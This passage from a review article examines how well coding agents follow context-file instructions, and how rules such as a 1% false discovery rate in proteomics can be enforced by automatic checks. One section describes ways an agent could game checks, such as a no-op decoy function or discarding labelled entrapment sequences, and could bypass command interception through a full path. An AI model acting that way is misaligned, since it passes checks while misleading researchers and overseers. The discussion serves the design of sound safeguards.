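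Small samples explain part of the split between instructions that agents always followed and those they never followed. The median instruction had three applicable commits, and 540 had one, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%. But if agents had followed every instruction at random 60% of the time, only about 28% of the instructions with three commits would have been followed always or never ($0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.28$). Among instructions with three or more commits, the actual share was 87%.

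Faulty checking programs are a bigger worry. When one of the researchers reviewed 94 of the programs by hand, only 67 (71.3%) correctly tested their instruction. The most common fault was testing for an example given in the context file, such as a particular file name, as if it were the requirement. A program with this fault could fail every commit, even if the agent had followed the actual instruction.

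Other programs were too lenient. Most of them (62%) passed a commit that contained nothing relevant to check. The team filtered out irrelevant commits by file type, but some probably got through. The programs also examined whole files instead of just the agent's changes, so an old violation could count against the agent repeatedly. Errors like these repeat, so they shift the average and also create false "always" and "never" results. The split is probably real, but the true shares could differ noticeably from 54% and 37%.

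The study also can't show that the files caused the compliance, since an agent may name its variables in the required style without being told to. Agents followed rules about implementation details more often than rules about testing (63.6% against 49.2%). Copilot's average compliance was 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex, but their context files contained different mixes of instructions.

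### One rule in four wordings

Experiments can rule out habit as the reason for compliance by testing a rule that no agent would follow by accident. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one line to the end of the context file in 86 programming tasks from ten projects. The agent had to put the comment "# @tracked" directly below the opening line of every Python function it added or changed. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

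The team wrote the rule in four ways:

- **Direct:** add the comment to every function you add or modify.
- **With a reason:** do so because a code-audit system uses the comment to identify functions that agents have touched.
- **Conditional:** if you add or modify a function, add the comment.
- **Prohibition:** never add or modify a function without the comment.

| Model and scaffold | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
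|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, qwen-code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, qwen-code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

All four versions require the same thing, yet Sonnet 5's compliance ranged from 17% to 72%. Wording made a significant difference for every model except Qwen3-Coder-Next, which almost never complied. For the other three, the conditional version got less compliance than both the direct version and the version with a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional instruction is easier to overlook because the agent must first judge whether it applies. Giving a reason raised compliance for gpt-oss-120b, lowered it for Sonnet 5 and made no difference for Opus 5. The team tried only one sentence of each kind, so some of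 the effect may come from those particular sentences.

These results are a problem for grounding documents, which naturally contain many conditions and prohibitions. Warnings apply only when the user departs from a default, and hard constraints tend to be written with the word "never". Sonnet 5 followed the prohibition at a low rate, which is another reason to write hard constraints as extra steps where possible. But a field has to write a single file for all the agents its members use, and no wording was best for all of them.

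The team ran the two open-weight models only in qwen-code, so their very poor results could be due to the models, the scaffold or the combination. Palmblad and colleagues did get refusals from an open-weight model, but they ran it in Claude Code.

### Long files and long sessions

Anthropic's advice to keep context files under 200 lines implies that agents follow long files less well. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule required almost the same marker comment as before, but this time it included a reason. No model wrote the comment without the file, so all the compliance came from the instruction.

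McMillan varied the length of the file (25 to 500 lines), the position of the rule in it, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect. Sonnet 4.6 marked 60% of functions with the 25-line file and 64% with the 500-line file. The evidence for no effect is strongest for length and contradiction, where the data were about 10 times (length) and 19 times (contradiction) as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. For position and the number of files, the experiment could have missed differences of up to about six percentage points.

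Palmblad and colleagues found that compliance fell with a hostile CLAUDE.md that ordered the agent to disregard scientific validity. In McMillan's test of contradictions, the second file only banned a kind of comment and did not mention the rule it contradicted. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

The task made much more difference than the file. Sonnet 4.6 marked 71% of functions when it built a new dashboard page and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more code. Each additional function reduced the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. If an agent starts with a 75% chance of marking its first function (odds of 3 to 1), its chance for the fifteenth would be:

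$$3 \times 0.944^{14} \approx 1.34, \qquad \frac{1.34}{1 + 1.34} \approx 57\%$$

The actual decline was less regular than this. Of the three tasks that produced many functions, one had a steep decline and another had no overall trend. In sessions with a lapse, the first lapse typically came at the fourth function. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs replication.

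Two other papers also report that models follow some instructions less as sessions get longer. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that in sessions of more than 15 tool calls, models consistently stopped following instructions such as running the tests after every edit. The developers now insert short reminders during the session. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that in long sessions three of four models increasingly broke rules to leave something out but kept following rules to include something.

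Palmblad and colleagues used a single-request test, so they couldn't have observed such a decline. In real work, an agent might write the code that reads the spectra, then the search, then the error control. The rule on error control, which is the most important one, would then apply late in the session, when compliance may be weaker.

An agent that mentions a rule won't necessarily follow it either. In the 112 McMillan sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction, it still left the comment off 28% of the functions.

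### Most of the rules, but seldom all

An agent has to follow a grounding document's many rules alongside the other instructions in its context. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 tasks in three scaffolds, with an average of 33 requirements per task. The requirements came from context files, system prompts, users' requests and other sources, and language models judged whether the agent had met them. The models met between 80% and 86% of the requirements that applied, but met all of them in only 10% to 28% of tasks.

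Even the lower figures are higher than they would be if agents failed each requirement independently. An agent with an independent 86% chance of meeting each of 33 requirements would meet them all less than 1% of the time ($0.86^{33} \approx 0.007$). Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the eight, met them all in 28% of tasks, so its failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks or on particular rules. This fits the finding that agents consistently follow some instructions and ignore others.

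The stricter measure matters more for a hard constraint, because a program that meets 32 of 33 requirements can still produce a worthless list of proteins if the one it misses is the false discovery rate (FDR) requirement.

Ding and colleagues also told four of the models which checks they had failed. This raised the share of tasks they completed perfectly by 7 to 17 percentage points, but every model still fell short on more than half of the tasks. Feedback about one missing disclosure or test, as in Yang and colleagues' study, is much easier to act on than a list of different failures.

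The models did noticeably worse on rules in SKILL.md files, which gives Palmblad and colleagues another reason to keep hard constraints out of them.

### Do context files improve the work?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context files help agents complete real programming tasks. On 138 tasks from 12 little-known projects, files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4% compared with having no file, and files written by language models lowered it by 2%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Context files increased costs, typically by about 20%.

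The agents did what the files asked, but this seldom turned a failed task into a successful one. They used a Python tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 over 288 runs and again found no measurable effect on correctness. Each agent attempted at most 17 tasks, and Khatri calculated that a study of this size would detect even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time. When agents narrowly missed a solution, it was usually because they had implemented it badly, not because they lacked information about the project. In one task, the program had to renew a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code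 that waited for a request to fail and then tried again.

Both studies counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests, but passing tests doesn't show that a scientific result is valid. A proteomics program with badly built decoys might pass every test its developer wrote. A grounding document could therefore be valuable even if it never raised these success rates. But Khatri's explanation suggests that its effect would be limited, because an agent may accept that it must control the FDR, try to do so and still get the decoys wrong.

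In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, files written by developers did significantly better than files written by models. This is only weak evidence against the idea that language models could draft interim grounding documents, because nearly all the drafts by the stronger models included overviews of the code, which did not help agents find their way around it. A draft built from a field's published guidelines would have quite different content.

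### When the user asks for something else

So far the agent had no reason to disobey, but a hard constraint is most useful when the user asks for something it forbids. AI companies train their models to handle such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions by authority. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) puts the system prompt first, then the user, then the earlier conversation, then tool output. A product's developer normally writes its system prompt, so the developer's instructions are meant to outrank the user's.

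A context file has no fixed place in this order because each scaffold inserts it into the prompt differently. Ding and colleagues tested models on 32 scenarios, each containing one contradiction. When the user's request conflicted with the project's file, the models followed the user in 67% to 96% of cases. When the system prompt conflicted with the file, they followed the system prompt in 61% to 94%. Conflicts between the user and the system prompt split fairly evenly, with models following the user in 40% to 64% of cases.

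User instructions should override an ordinary context file, as the AGENTS.md convention specifies. A user who wants to ignore the project's naming style for an afternoon should be able to. But a hard constraint should hold even when the user's instructions conflict with it. The results support Palmblad and colleagues' advice to load the grounding document through the system prompt, but they also show that this may not be enough.

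Models followed the system prompt more often in a larger test. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) found that 32 model configurations followed the system prompt's rule over a conflicting user request 84.6% of the time on average. Among the 12 it reports in most detail, the rate ranged from 60% to 98%. Models were best at staying within permitted topics and worst at obeying limits on which tools they could use. For one set of rules, average compliance rose from 78% to 93% when the system prompt also told the model not to let anyone override them. This is consistent with Palmblad and colleagues' impression that firm language gives a grounding document much of its authority.

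Kariyappa and Suh read the reasoning that models produced before answering to study how they fail to follow the hierarchy. A model might miss the higher-ranked rule, notice both instructions but rank them wrongly, or reason correctly and still break the rule. Failures generally became more common as the conversation between the rule and the request grew longer.

In one of their tests, the system prompt required answers in English and the user later asked for French. Compliance by Google's Gemma 4 fell from 62% to zero as the gap between the two instructions grew from one exchange to eight. Yet when the researchers asked the model only whether the instructions conflicted, it was right nearly every time. It could recognise the conflict but didn't reliably act on it while answering, which supports making the check a separate step.

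Models may do worse with scientific constraints than these benchmarks suggest, at least where the conflict takes expertise to spot. The contradiction between English and French is obvious from the words alone. But when a scientist asks for every match with a score above 50, the model will see a conflict only if it recognises that a fixed score is one of the "ad hoc significance thresholds" that the proteomics draft forbids.

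### Why the rates can't be combined

It would be convenient to average these studies into one compliance rate for coding agents, but they count different things.

| Study | What counts as one case | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Voria and colleagues | An instruction, averaged over its commits | 60% |
| Tsuchida and colleagues | A session in which every function has the comment | 0–78% |
| McMillan | A single function | 55–82%, depending on the model |
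| Ding and colleagues | A requirement within a task | 80–86% |
| Ding and colleagues | A task with every requirement met | 10–28% |
| McCauley and colleagues | A system rule that conflicts with a user's request | 85% on average |

The compliance rate can change greatly with the unit of measurement. In McMillan's main experiment, Sonnet 4.6 marked about 63% of all functions, but only 394 of the 1,150 sessions (34%) had no omissions.

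The studies also cover different models. Voria and colleagues compared products rather than individual models. The newest models in the controlled experiments are Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Newer versions usually did better than the ones they replaced. MiniMax's M2.1 met every requirement in 18% of the *OctoBench* tasks, compared with 10% for M2. In McCauley and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 followed the system prompt's rules 98% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-5.2.

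More capable models don't always follow instructions more often, however. In McMillan's experiment, Opus 4.6 marked 55% of functions, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 marked 68% with the same file. Opus 4.7 reached 82%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, and in 18 of 100 sessions with a context file it asked a question instead of writing code. Stronger models have come out since these studies, so the rates probably understate how often the best agents follow instructions now. Still, Opus 5 broke a one-line rule in more than a fifth of sessions even with the best of the four wordings.

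### Are agents more obedient than authors?

Agents met a much larger share of their requirements than researchers did, but the two groups worked under different conditions. The median *PLOS ONE* paper met about 40% of the ARRIVE items even with a compulsory checklist, while agents met at least 80% of the requirements in *OctoBench*. The checklist reached the researchers too late for them to change their experiments, whereas Ding and colleagues made sure that a capable agent could carry out every task.

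An easier item gives a fairer comparison. Of the *PLOS ONE* papers with the checklist, 74% described the animals' living conditions, while Opus 5 added its marker comment in 64% to 78% of sessions. The comparison is crude because the tasks are very different, but it suggests that how easy a rule is to follow may matter as much as whether a person or an agent has to follow it.

Agents have advantages over human authors. They don't resent paperwork, and a reminder or a fresh session can help if their compliance falls during a long session. But their compliance depends on details that would hardly matter to a person. An author would presumably take "always give an accession number" and "never submit without an accession number" as the same rule, but a similar change of wording cut Sonnet 5's compliance from 72% to 17%. If a laboratory switched from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 to save money, its agent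 could go from mostly following a prohibition to mostly ignoring it, even if nobody edited the file.

Palmblad and colleagues' revised claim that agents "seem" easier to instruct is therefore reasonable for simple rules that ask a strong model to add something. There is much less evidence for it when the agent has to refuse a request or make a difficult statistical judgment.

Agents are easier to experiment on than human authors, though. A journal that rewords its instructions may wait a year for enough new papers to see whether authors behave differently. A standards body could test several versions of a hard constraint on the main coding agents before publishing it, then repeat the test whenever a new model came out.

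## Turning written rules into automatic checks

Better wording can make an agent more likely to follow a rule, but an automatic check works even if the rule has no effect on the model's output. Someone has to write the check, though, and a context file with fifty instructions might need fifty small programs. In 2026, several research groups had language models write them.

### From a sentence to a test

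Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that turns a context file into checks. Suppose a developer has written "Use pytest", the name of a testing tool, under the headings "Backend" and "Testing". ContextCov handles the instruction in five steps:

1. It extracts the instruction together with its headings.
2. A language model rewrites the instruction to stand alone, as a rule that all backend tests must use pytest. Without the headings, the rule might wrongly apply to the whole project.
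3. The model sorts the rule by type. It may concern the commands an agent runs, patterns in the code, dependencies between parts of the project, or a design principle that takes judgment to apply.
4. Another model writes a check suited to that type.
5. If the agent breaks the rule, it receives a message that names the rule and the violation, and it can then correct its work.

One rule about commands, from the context file for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, is that agents must never run "npm run compile". To enforce it, ContextCov puts a small script in front of the real npm program. If an agent types the forbidden command, the script blocks it and prints instructions for what to do instead, even if the agent never read the file. The script doesn't call a language model when it runs. Only the checks on design principles do, and they issue warnings instead of blocking.

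Context files are often vague, and ContextCov interprets them strictly. If a file contains the instruction "Use pnpm" (pnpm is a tool for installing software packages), the system blocks three rival tools everywhere in the project. Sharma accepts that this will cause false alarms. Developers can fix a false alarm by rewording the instruction or adding an exception, but a missed violation may go unnoticed.

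### Compliance, bug fixes and false alarms

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 projects, using GPT-5.2 in the OpenCode scaffold. In one group of runs, the agent had only the context file in its prompt. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the agent's changes against the file and sent comments. In the third, ContextCov's checks provided the feedback. The agent could receive up to five rounds of feedback in the second and third groups.

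| | Rules in the prompt | Review by a model | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes with no violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

ContextCov's lead in compliance is partly a result of the scoring method, because Sharma scored all three groups with ContextCov's own checks. Agents in the third group had already seen the results of those checks and had several chances to satisfy them. The 88.3% therefore shows that agents can usually fix what a check reports, but it is weaker evidence that they followed the rules as the developers meant them.

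The 50.3% for model review is also doubtful because the paper gives identical figures for ContextCov's checks and the reviewing model's own verdicts: 151 of these 300 submissions passed, with an average of 1.01 violations. The match looks like a reporting error, since the two methods disagreed widely on the runs with rules only in the prompt (67% against 29% without violations). Sharma's conclusion that review by a model made compliance worse therefore needs confirmation.

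The checks don't seem to have reduced the number of bugs agents fixed. Agents fixed 172 with ContextCov and 159 with the rules only in the prompt (p = 0.031), but Sharma made three such comparisons without adjusting for the number, so the improvement could be due to chance. Of the 265 submissions without violations, 109 (41%) still failed to fix the bug. ContextCov runs took 29% longer than runs without feedback. Its feedback took 28 seconds per task, compared with 134 for model review, and required sending about a third as much text to a language model.

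Language models drafted the context files from the projects' documentation and settings, then wrote 788 checks. Developers can inspect and edit such checks before using them. When Sharma ran the checks on the projects' existing code, they flagged 5,435 possible violations. Human reviewers examined a random 384 and agreed with 82.8%, judging about one in six to be a false alarm. The 82.8% figure doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed. Voria and colleagues measured something different, whether their generated programs tested the right thing, and found that 71% did.

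### Rules left unchecked

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns users' corrections into lasting rules. If a user complains about leftover debugging files, for example, the agent should clean them up in later tasks too. The system checks simple rules, such as word limits, with a program and uses a language model to judge rules that need interpretation. If a rule is clear but the system can't produce a reliable check for it, the agent still receives the rule as guidance. The system leaves ambiguous rules inactive.

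Before using a check, TellOnce tests it on three to nine examples, including some that follow the rule, some that break it and some where it doesn't apply. One model call writes and labels the examples, and another labels them without seeing the first call's labels. The two sets of labels must match, and the check must then get every example right.

Of the 31 clearly specified rules in Zhou and colleagues' test, 19 could not be judged reliably from what the system could observe, and it correctly wrote no checks for them. Eight of the other 12 got a check that passed all its examples, so only about a quarter of the 31 rules were ready for automatic checking. The share could be quite different for scientific rules. A field could still usefully mark each hard constraint in its grounding document as checked or unchecked, so that users know which ones depend entirely on the agent following the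 text.

Checking helped where it was possible. In a separate test based on one developer's past corrections, six models followed 31.6% of the applicable preferences with no rules, about 55% with the rules as text, and 70.1% when the rules came with explicit criteria that the system also used to check the work.

When TellOnce lacks the evidence to tell whether a rule was followed, it records the result as "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance but doesn't stop the work. ContextCov blocks ambiguous cases. Neither policy suits every scientific rule. Blocking is reasonable when the agent can easily supply the missing evidence, but an agent that can't supply it would be stuck.

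Experts can make generated checks more accurate by providing worked examples. In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten building regulations. Experts wrote a plain-language interpretation of each rule and labelled parts of a digital building model with the correct verdicts, but didn't have to write any code. AI agents then wrote a checking program and revised it until it agreed with the experts or reached a limit of 30 rounds. On separate test cases, the average accuracy across four AI models was 85%, compared with 47% when a model worked from the written rule alone. A proteomics standards body could similarly publish sets of search results with known error rates, so that anyone writing a check could test it against them.

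### Checking a 1% false discovery rate

The choice of check matters a great deal in Palmblad and colleagues' example of a hard constraint, a false discovery rate (FDR) of at most 1%. Because its decoys are badly built, the home-made search program reports an FDR of 1% when the true rate is 2%, so it would pass a check of the reported rate alone.

A check could search the code for a step that creates decoys and uses them to calculate the FDR. This is quick and needs no data. It would catch a program that keeps every match with a score above 50. But the home-made program would pass, because it has decoys and divides the right numbers. A program that defines a decoy function but never calls it might also pass.

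A check could recompute the rate from the program's output by counting the decoys and targets it accepted and repeating the division. This would catch a program that printed "1%" without calculating anything. The home-made program would still pass, because 100 decoys divided by 10,000 targets is 1%.

The R package described in *Verifiable FDR Diagnostics for Proteomics* has a better test for this fault. It checks whether about half of the low-confidence matches, most of which should be wrong, are decoys. In the home-made program, wrong matches land on decoys half as often as on targets, so only about a third of them would be decoys. Among 3,000 wrong matches, the test would find about 1,000 decoys instead of 1,500, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

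But this test only works if the program exports its decoys and low-confidence matches, not just the matches it accepted at 1%. The October release of the package, *Assessing False Discovery Rate Claims in Proteomics* (2026), also recomputes the decoy ratio and supports entrapment tests. A guide to the package, *diagFDR*, warns that one of the package's other checks, which uses approximate p-values, can't detect scoring problems that affect targets and decoys equally.

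**Running an entrapment test.** An entrapment test, which counts matches to sequences known to be absent from the sample, doesn't rely on the program's own decoys, so it can expose faults in them. Suppose the entrapment set is as large as the real one ($r = 1$) and the program reports 10,000 discoveries, of which 150 are entrapment sequences. Wen and colleagues' formulas give a lower bound and a combined estimate:

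$$\text{lower bound} = \frac{N_E}{N_T + N_E} = \frac{150}{10{,}000} = 1.5\%$$

$$\text{combined estimate} = \frac{N_E\,(1 + 1/r)}{N_T + N_E} = \frac{150 \times 2}{10{,}000} = 3\%$$

The claim of 1% is unsound because even the lower bound is above 1%. If the combined estimate were below 1%, the claim would probably be sound.

| Entrapment hits among 10,000 discoveries | Lower bound | Combined estimate | Verdict on a claimed 1% |
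|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 0.8% | Supported |
| 80 | 0.8% | 1.6% | Inconclusive |
| 150 | 1.5% | 3.0% | Fails |

These verdicts need a large dataset because the FDR is an average over many possible experiments, while an entrapment test estimates the share of errors in one. If the true rate were 1%, a list of 10,000 discoveries would contain about 50 entrapment hits, so 150 would be very hard to explain by chance. In a list of only 200 discoveries, three hits would also be 1.5% of the list but would be much weaker evidence of a higher rate.

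### What to do with an inconclusive result

Even the entrapment test might not catch the home-made program. About half of its 200 errors would land on entrapment sequences, giving a lower bound of 1% and a combined estimate of 2%, which is inconclusive. With an entrapment set of equal size, a program's actual error rate generally has to be more than twice its claimed rate before the program clearly fails.

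A larger entrapment set narrows the gap between the lower bound and the true error rate. If the set were five times the size of the real one and the true rate stayed at 2%, about 167 of the 200 errors would fall in it. The lower bound would be 1.7%, so the program would fail. But most of the database would be false sequences, and Wen and colleagues caution that this makes the search less like the one a laboratory wants to run.

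Wen and colleagues also introduced a paired estimate, which pairs each real peptide with a shuffled version of itself. The combined estimate assumes that every entrapment hit has one undetected error to match. The paired estimate uses the scores of the real partners to adjust that number:

$$\text{paired estimate} = \frac{N_E + A + 2B}{N_T + N_E}$$

Here $A$ is the number of entrapment hits whose real partner scored too low to make the list, and $B$ is the number whose partner made the list but scored lower than the entrapment hit. Suppose there are 60 entrapment hits among 10,000 discoveries, with $A = 25$ and $B = 2$. The combined estimate is 1.2%, which is inconclusive, but the paired estimate is 0.89%, which supports the claimed 1%.

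Results for real programs are often inconclusive, even with the paired estimate. Wen and colleagues assessed 24 combinations of program and dataset from data-independent acquisition (DIA). For peptides or peptide ions at a claimed 1%, they judged two valid, two invalid and 20 inconclusive. For proteins, they judged none valid, 21 invalid and three inconclusive.

A hook that blocked everything except a valid result would therefore have stopped 22 of the 24 peptide analyses, while one that blocked only clear failures would have stopped two. Wen and colleagues count an inconclusive result slightly against a program, since its developers should have to show that it works. That standard is fair for software developers, but for someone who only wants to analyse a sample, it would be more practical to block clear failures and attach a warning with both estimates to inconclusive results. *ProjDIA*,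 which presents a new scoring method for DIA data, already reports the raw entrapment rate and the combined estimate separately.

ProteoBench, a community project for comparing proteomics software, has a working version of this test. Palmblad and colleagues recommend the project as a source of future hard constraints. Its *DIA Ion Entrapment* module calculates all three estimates and classifies a program's result as valid, inconclusive or invalid. The module is still in alpha, uses one dataset from human plasma, and tests the FDR only for peptide ions across the whole experiment. It accepts output from only a few established programs, so a home-made program would have to produce one of the accepted file formats to be tested there.

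A valid result on that dataset wouldn't guarantee valid results on others. Wen and colleagues tested the DIA program DIA-NN at a claimed false discovery rate of 1%. They estimated the actual rate at 0.7% to 1.3% on several ordinary datasets, but 2.3% to 4.7% on single-cell data.

### Rules that resist checking

The FDR rule is relatively easy to check because it concerns a number. *SciMIF* (2026), a benchmark for scientific instructions, uses programs to check units, numerical precision and output format, but it uses a language model to judge whether an answer applied the required scientific method.

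Rules about study design are harder still to check automatically, because the check depends on facts about the experiment. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* lists invalid permutation tests among the hard constraints of its neuroimaging platform. A permutation test shuffles the labels on the data many times to see how often chance alone would produce the observed result. The shuffling is valid only if the labels are interchangeable. If each patient had two scans, for example, shuffling the scans as if they came from different people could give a misleading answer. A program can catch this error only if the records show which scans came from the same patient.

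Other rules are hard to check because breaking them leaves too little evidence. A field might forbid researchers to choose an FDR threshold after looking at the results, but the final code shows only the chosen threshold, not any others that someone tried and deleted. TellOnce has a similar problem with a rule to preserve comments that explain why the code uses a workaround. If the system didn't record the old comment before the agent edited the file, it can't check whether the explanation survived. A scaffold can log more of the agent's work, but not what the user did before opening the session.

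Where the field disagrees, as it does about which sequences to use for entrapment, someone has to choose a side before writing the check. Wen and colleagues prefer shuffled sequences to sequences from another species, because it isn't clear how distantly related the other species should be, and its proteins may contaminate the sample. Critics they cite consider it circular to use shuffled sequences to test a program that relies on shuffled decoys. Wen and colleagues concede that this objection has some merit, but point out that it doesn't affect the lower bound, which only requires that the entrapment sequences be absent from the sample. A body could therefore avoid the dispute by blocking programs only on the lower bound.

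### Blocking valid new methods

A check that requires a particular method can block a better one. Wen and colleagues tested two procedures that calculate p-values from decoys instead of making targets and decoys compete for each spectrum. Both appeared to keep the error rate well below the claimed level, though they made fewer discoveries. A check that required competition would reject both procedures.

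De novo sequencing programs work out a peptide directly from its spectrum, so they can find peptides that nobody has catalogued, but they have no database to add decoys to. InstaDeep's *Winnow* (2025) estimates the FDR for these programs by calibrating their confidence scores. An agent that had to include a decoy search in every program could not build a de novo sequencing tool, even for an expert with good reason to want one.

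It would be safer to check the result where possible and leave the choice of method open. Another way to limit the damage is to block the statistical claim instead of the whole analysis, as the neuroimaging platform does when a permutation test is invalid. Similarly, a proteomics scaffold could let a researcher run an experimental method but stop the program from labelling the results "1% FDR" until they pass a suitable test. Readers would then not mistake an untested error rate for an established one.

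An appeal process would also help. In TellOnce, an agent can dispute a judgment once before it delivers its work, by supplying evidence for another model call to review. The result applies only to that piece of work and doesn't change the rule. For a hard constraint, a human expert would be a better judge, because a mistaken agent might persuade another model.

### Passing the check without following the rule

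An agent that revises its code until a test passes may satisfy the test in a way the test's author didn't intend. If the test checks that a decoy function exists, the agent can add one that does nothing. ProteoBench's entrapment file marks the false sequences with a suffix so that the module can count them afterwards. A program that discarded every sequence with that suffix would report no entrapment hits and get a perfect result, whatever its true error rate.

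A user may ask for as many proteins as possible at 1% FDR, and weak error control produces longer lists. On the single-cell data, Wen and colleagues estimated that DIA-NN reported up to 48% more peptide ions at its claimed 1% FDR than it would have at an actual 1%. An agent that tried several versions of a program and kept the one with the most discoveries could choose the one with the worst error control, even without intending to deceive anyone.

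Agents can also bypass some checks. ContextCov intercepts commands by name, so an agent could avoid the script by calling the program using its full path. Sharma designed the system to correct agents that break rules by mistake and says it isn't a security barrier.

None of these evaluations measured how often agents pass a check without following the rule, but some precautions are easy to take. Anand and colleagues kept their test cases out of the agents' reach while the agents wrote the checkers. An entrapment test could run outside the agent's workspace, with newly shuffled sequences each time and no labels in the file the program receives. The agent would learn whether its program had passed and the estimated error rate, but not which sequences were false.

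## Non-specialist users and who could require a grounding document

Palmblad and colleagues want GROUNDING.md to protect users who can't spot an agent's mistakes or argue with it when it refuses a sound request, as a proteomics specialist could. These users are also the least likely to know that such a file exists, so someone else may have to load it for them or require them to use it.

### Agents still get the science wrong

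*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight coding agents 119 tasks from 98 scientific software projects in 20 fields. Most of the tasks are repairs. In one, a genomics program runs a statistical test that needs a count of every entry in a database, but the program stops counting at the end of the user's own file. It still returns a number, so the user has no reason to suspect a fault.

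Agents could run a set of public tests while they worked, but never saw the private tests that decided whether the repair was right. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, scored 96.6% on the public tests but passed every private test in only 47.9% of tasks. The other seven agents did so in between 14% and 42% of tasks. Stronger models have come out since August and would probably do better, but the gap shows that a user can learn little about whether a repair is right from seeing the public tests pass.

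Xu and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. Across all eight agents, the 639 classified failures divide as follows:

- incomplete repairs, such as a fix to one module that breaks its connection to another (33%)
- missing or mistaken scientific knowledge (28%)
- fixes that worked for the visible case but not for others governed by the same principle (24%)
- fixes that removed the symptom without finding the cause (15%)

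A grounding document could help when an agent lacks knowledge, but it would help much less when the agent has the rule and fails to update half of the program.

Extra scientific text didn't reliably help either. On 91 of the tasks, Xu and colleagues compared runs with and without guidance such as excerpts from papers and expert advice. GPT-5.6 solved 29 tasks with the guidance and 33 without it, while the weaker DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 21 with it and 15 without. Both differences could be due to chance. The comparison doesn't test a grounding document, because agents in both groups received the definitions and constraints each task required.

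The nearest thing to a large collection of such rules is a library of 163 skills from the company K-Dense, which Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scientific Agent Skills*. One skill tells the agent that 100 cells from each of three mice count as three independent samples, not 300. Without that rule, the agent could report a very convincing result from only three animals. Kassis and colleagues did not test whether the library improves scientific work, and they say that K-Dense's published benchmarks of several skills don't validate the collection.

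Tests of other skill collections have had mixed results. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports that expert-selected skills raised success rates by 51.9 percentage points on health care tasks but only 4.5 points on software engineering tasks, and lowered them on 16 of 84 tasks. Focused skills of moderate length raised success rates by 18.8 points, while exhaustive ones lowered them by 2.9. A field that put everything it knows into one grounding document might therefore make agents perform worse.

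Agents also have to pick the right skill. In *SkillCoach* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 18 to 88 when it had the skills it needed. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for choosing correctly fell from 98 to 78 when it also had unrelated skills and similar ones that didn't apply. K-Dense advises its users to name the skills they want, but someone who has never heard of the mistake with the mice can't ask for the skill that prevents it. This is a good argument for a file that is always loaded.

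### Users seldom catch the mistakes

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language explanations of eight AI analyses of marketing data. They warned participants at every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three who did best. The participants caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Participants were better at noticing a wrong step than a missing one, which is a problem for error control because an agent may leave error control out.

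In a second survey, Virk and Liu divided the explanations into clear steps. This helped people notice one fairly obvious flaw, which eight of nine caught, compared with five of ten before. The samples were tiny, and the AI was an older open-weight model. There seems to be no similar study of scientists working outside their own field. But these participants knew marketing, expected mistakes and had money at stake. A busy clinician who asks for a protein analysis may have none of those advantages.

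Researchers who write code for a living don't check AI-written code much more formally. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a recent task. Of these researchers, 52.8% said they had run the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than they trusted themselves. Researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably linked to how they had checked. Some may have done more checking than they reported, but running a program would not reveal badly built decoys.

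*Rapid Development of Omics Data Analysis Applications through Vibe Coding* (Meyer, 2025) describes a proteomics app built with four prompts. Meyer wrote none of the code but contributed considerable expertise. *The VIBE-HI framework* counts the app among tools built by clinicians, but Meyer is a computational biologist. The first prompt asked by name for a correction that prevents large numbers of false positives. When the results included some poor samples, Meyer compared them with the original study and asked for a filter to remove them.

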